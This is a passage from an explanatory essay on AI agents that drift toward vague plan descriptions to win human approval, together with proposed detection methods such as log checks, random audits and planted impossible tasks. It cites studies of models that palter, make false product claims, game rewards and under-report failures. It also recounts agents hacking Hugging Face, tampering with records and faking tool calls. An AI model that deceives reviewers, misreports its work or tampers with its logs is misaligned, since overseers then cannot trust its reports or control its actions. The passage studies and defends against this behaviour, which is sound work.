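With p = 0.02 and the same invented rates, the agent earns 0.989 for reporting the goal, 0.968 for the commands and 0.889 for the expanded steps. The agent therefore earns the least for the expanded steps, the format worth most to the company. The difference is much larger for risky plans, since readers approve 95 per cent of those described by a goal and 35 per cent of those with expanded steps.

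Research on political messages supports the idea that vagueness wins approval. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) cites experiments with more than 22,000 people in 14 European countries, in which vague messages worked better than explicit ones when it was critical to avoid objections.

Liang and colleagues tested how training for user satisfaction affects a model's honesty. They compared small Llama models before and after this training, in a simulated shop where customers could see only the prices. When the model didn't know whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that it did 20.9 per cent of the time before training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When it knew the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The model's estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims. Training also increased paltering, which is misleading people with true statements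 such as "I freed up disk space".

Other kinds of reward can produce vagueness too. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning by rewarding surface features of its answers. The model produced longer text with more citations and jargon, and avoided committing to an answer. A score designed to detect this problem also improved, so it failed to reveal the problem.

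Training can also change reporting when the reward doesn't depend on it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The share of puzzles it solved varied from 34 to 49 per cent between runs, while the share of failures it admitted varied from 26 to 90 per cent, largely by chance. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68 per cent before training to 63 per cent after. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), groups of agents trained together continued to recognise problems such as an unsafe product, but they reported them to people less often in two of three scenarios. The researchers could not isolate the cause.

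None of these experiments trained an agent on approvals of its plans and then measured how detailed its descriptions were. A direct test would train some copies of an agent on approvals from readers who see only its text, and others on approvals from readers who also see the commands and the file list. Researchers would then count how many irreversible steps each agent named individually. If only the agents judged on their text moved towards broader wording, pressure to win approval would be the likely cause. Researchers would need to repeat each kind of training several times, because Feng and colleagues showed how much two runs can differ by chance.

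An explicit rule may help prevent the drift. Feng and colleagues also taught models a neutral phrase. When the training didn't determine when to use the phrase, its frequency varied from 0 to 90 per cent between runs. When a marker in the question determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A rule such as "name every folder you will delete and give the location of another copy" might be similarly stable, though nobody has tested it under pressure for approval.

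### Log checks and random audits

A company can look for drift by comparing approved plans with the action log. For every deletion, overwrite or upload in the log, the harness would find the sentence the manager approved and check whether it named the affected file or folder. The company would track the share of these irreversible actions whose targets were named, alongside the approval rate. If approvals rise while the share holds steady, the agent's plans may be getting better, but if the share falls, the agent may be winning approval through vagueness. The omission score would not show that fall because it weights all actions equally.

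Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's style with signs that its reviewers are tired. If the agent's wording gets smoother as the manager's reviews get shorter through the afternoon, the agent may be adapting to a less careful reader.

These checks work only if the agent can't alter the log. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation into the incident. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that some agents expected a scorer to inspect their records and tested ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

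Even an unaltered log may not show whether another copy of the accounts exists, so the company also needs audits. It would pick approved plans at random and give each one to a rested reviewer, with the commands, the storage records and plenty of time to check them. If the reviewer would have refused the plan, the original description failed the same-verdict test.

Random audits are much better at finding a general drift toward vague reports than at finding a rare dangerous plan. Suppose 200 of 10,000 plans are risky and managers approve 190 of them because the agent states only its goal. An audit of 1 per cent of approved plans has about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of those 190. If only two plans are risky and managers approve both, the chance is about 2 per cent. Auditors can also see vague wording in harmless plans, so a hundred audits could reveal the drift before it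 does any damage. To catch rare dangers, the company should also audit every plan whose log contains an irreversible deletion.

Developers can also use audit results in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from an AI evaluator's judgements of its reasoning, but eventually its reward kept rising while its accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 per cent of the questions prevented the collapse. This suggests that small audits could help, although looking up a known answer is easier than finding out whether a company has another copy of its accounts. The legal model's improved diagnostic score is a reason to keep some audits out of training, so that the agent can't learn to satisfy all of them.

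Some tests should have no successful answer. Wahi recommends planting cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted. On the server, the company could ask for 200 gigabytes of free space on a test machine where the only folder that large holds the sole copy of some records. An honest plan would have to explain this problem. If the agent instead wrote "free up disk space by removing old backups", the company would know that the plan's wording had become too vague to approve.
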